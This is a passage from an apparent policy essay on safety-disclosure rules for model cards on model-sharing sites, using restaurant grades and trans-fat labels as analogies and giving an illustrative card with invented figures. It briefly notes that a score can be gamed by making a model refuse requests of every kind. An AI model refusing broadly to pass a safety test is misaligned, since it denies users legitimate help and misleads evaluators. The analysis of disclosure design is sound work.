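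In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho and colleagues challenged the finding that the grades reduced illness. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so hospital admissions would have fallen anyway. Other counties in the region that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent effect. Customers may still have paid attention to the grades, but the best-known evidence of a health benefit did not hold up.

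Grades can also become too generous to be useful. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. An inspector can avoid an argument by turning an 89 into a 90, and a restaurant can clean up just for the inspection. A letter grade for model safety would create the same pressure around each cut-off. Publishing the number of harmful requests a model fulfilled instead would remove the cut-off, although an uploader could still pick a lenient judge.

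Trans-fat labels worked mainly by getting companies to change their products. From January 2006, US food companies had to list the grams of trans fat per serving on the nutrition label, and many changed their recipes. In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019), Shangguan and colleagues estimated that labelling reduced the trans fat in products by about 64%. Lawsuits, bad publicity and local limits on restaurants also pushed US companies to cut trans fat, so the label alone does not explain the US decline.

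Companies could print "0 g" for trans fat if a serving contained less than half a gram. A producer could therefore print "0 g" by defining a smaller serving, and someone who ate several servings would consume more trans fat than the label suggested.

An uploader who had to publish a poor safety score might similarly add safety examples to the training data and test again. But they could also improve the score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, as may have happened with one function-calling derivative in *Safety Direction Adapter*. A rule should therefore require uploaders to also publish the share of harmless requests that the model accepts. Food companies also had a stronger reason to improve their products than most hobbyists have, because they had sales to protect.

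### Five possible rules

No sharing site appears to have tried any of the following rules in full, so the effects in the table are inferences from the evidence on cards, other mandates and economic theory.

| Rule | Likely effect on text | Likely effect on testing | Likely effect on uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a risk section | Many more sections, mostly boilerplate | None | Almost none |
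| Disclose known risks | Some specific warnings, many statements that none are known | A small fall among those who would have tested | Some uploaders with bad results stay away |
| Run a stated test and publish the result | Comparable numbers, some of them false | A large rise | A noticeable fall, especially among hobbyists |
| Publish a result or the words "not tested" | Mostly "not tested", which is usually true | Little change, or a small rise if users filter by it | Almost none |
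| The platform fills in the base model and flags copied text | More complete family histories and clearer sources | None | Almost none |

Requiring a risk section would repeat what has happened on Hugging Face, where most risk sections are unedited template text. If the rule were enforced, the sections would probably look more like the risk factors in company reports. Volunteers could comply by pasting a paragraph or having a tool such as RiskRAG draft one, so the rule would do little good, though it would also add little work for anyone who might object to writing an essay about a free model.

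A duty to disclose known risks would make uploaders reveal some bad results they now keep to themselves. It would also discourage testing, as Polinsky and Shavell predict. A volunteer might reasonably worry about being punished for forgetting to disclose a minor fault. The rule could address this by covering only recorded test results for the uploaded version and protecting people who report them in good faith. These limits would make the rule fairer, but the easiest way to comply would still be not to test.

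Requiring uploaders to run a specified test would produce the most new information, as requiring clinical trials does for drugs. Everyone would have to use the same questions, settings and judge, or uploaders would choose the easiest combination. Some would withdraw their models rather than test them. The owners of two older Stable Diffusion versions said they had withdrawn theirs partly because of the AI Act.

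The main objection to this rule is the burden on volunteers, though the computing can be cheap. Princeton University's *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a ranking based on a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, lists a cost of $2.46 for a run on Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 50 times the size of the example model. At that price, testing each of the 97,940 models in Erfan and colleagues' study once would cost about $241,000. The true cost would be higher, because someone would have to load rarely used models onto rented hardware and repeat each run, and many would need a different test. Still, a large site could afford to run a basic test itself. It could also limit the duty to the 200 most downloaded models, which would spare nearly every hobbyist.

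An uploader without results could follow the "not tested" rule in a few seconds. The closest precedent is the US health-software rule, which required a product to show when no outside validation was available. The words "not tested" are accurate and spare readers from guessing what a blank section means, even though uploaders might object that they make a careful hobby project look dangerous. The EvalEval Coalition similarly displays missing fields beside completed ones on its site and treats an unreported safety benchmark result as information.

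If nearly every card had the words "not tested", readers might stop noticing them, as doctors may with boxed warnings. A search filter for tested models would help even people who never open the card. The rule's main weakness is that an uploader could hide a bad result by writing "not tested". Outsiders could still publish their own results if the uploader could not remove them.

Automatic filling would leave most of the work to the platform. The platform could take the base model's name from the training settings and have the uploader confirm it. It could then compare the new card with the base model's and mark identical passages as "copied from the base model's card". For passages about safety, it could also ask the uploader to choose between "checked for this model" and "not checked".

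Some uploaders would dislike having their text flagged when they had good reason to copy it. A neutral label would avoid accusing them and would help readers even when the copied text was accurate. The feature would not produce new safety results. Anyone determined to hide copying could have a language model paraphrase the passage, so the feature would mostly help honest people who had not thought about which statements still applied.

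### The example card, written twice

The example model is the open chat model that someone fine-tuned to write better code. A generic card for it might read:

> This powerful model is ideal for a wide range of coding tasks. We trained it on diverse, high-quality data. Like all language models, it may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Users should assess the risks for their own use case and apply appropriate safeguards.

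The same text would fit a different model if "coding" were changed to "medical". The version below is about as easy to read and far more specific. Its names and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | ExampleChat 8B, version 2.1 |
| Change | Retrained all weights on 100 million tokens of code; added no safety examples |
| Source of training text | 70% public code; 30% written by ExampleCoder 70B |
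| File tested | Fingerprint begins 7c41e9 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 212 to 231 of 440 SORRY-Bench requests in five runs; base model 88 to 97 |
| Malicious code requests fulfilled | 58 of 200; base model 9 |
| Harmless coding requests answered | 194 of 200; base model 191 |
| Test settings | Temperature 0.7, no system prompt, the benchmark's own judge, 3 November 2026; request sets linked |
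| Known failure | 14 of 50 database queries allowed an attacker to insert commands |
| Intended use | Writing Python and SQL with human review |
| Excluded use | Public chatbots without a filter for malicious code requests |
| Not tested | Role-play, conversations over several turns, languages other than English |
| Report a problem | Discussion page; the uploader checks it weekly |

The comparison with the base model gives the card the main strength of the drug facts box. A developer can see at once that the model needs a filter and can rerun the tests to check the figures. The platform could fill in the base model and the fingerprint, and the uploader could copy most of the other entries from the training settings and test reports.

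A reader still cannot confirm some entries from the weights, such as the claim that another model wrote 30% of the training text or that the uploader skipped the role-play tests. The intended-use entries could also fit other coding models, so they only partly pass the second test.

If someone compressed this model and pasted in the whole table, the fingerprint would not match the new file. The site could then keep the rows on training data, label the scores as the parent model's, and show "not tested" for the compressed copy until someone reran the tests.
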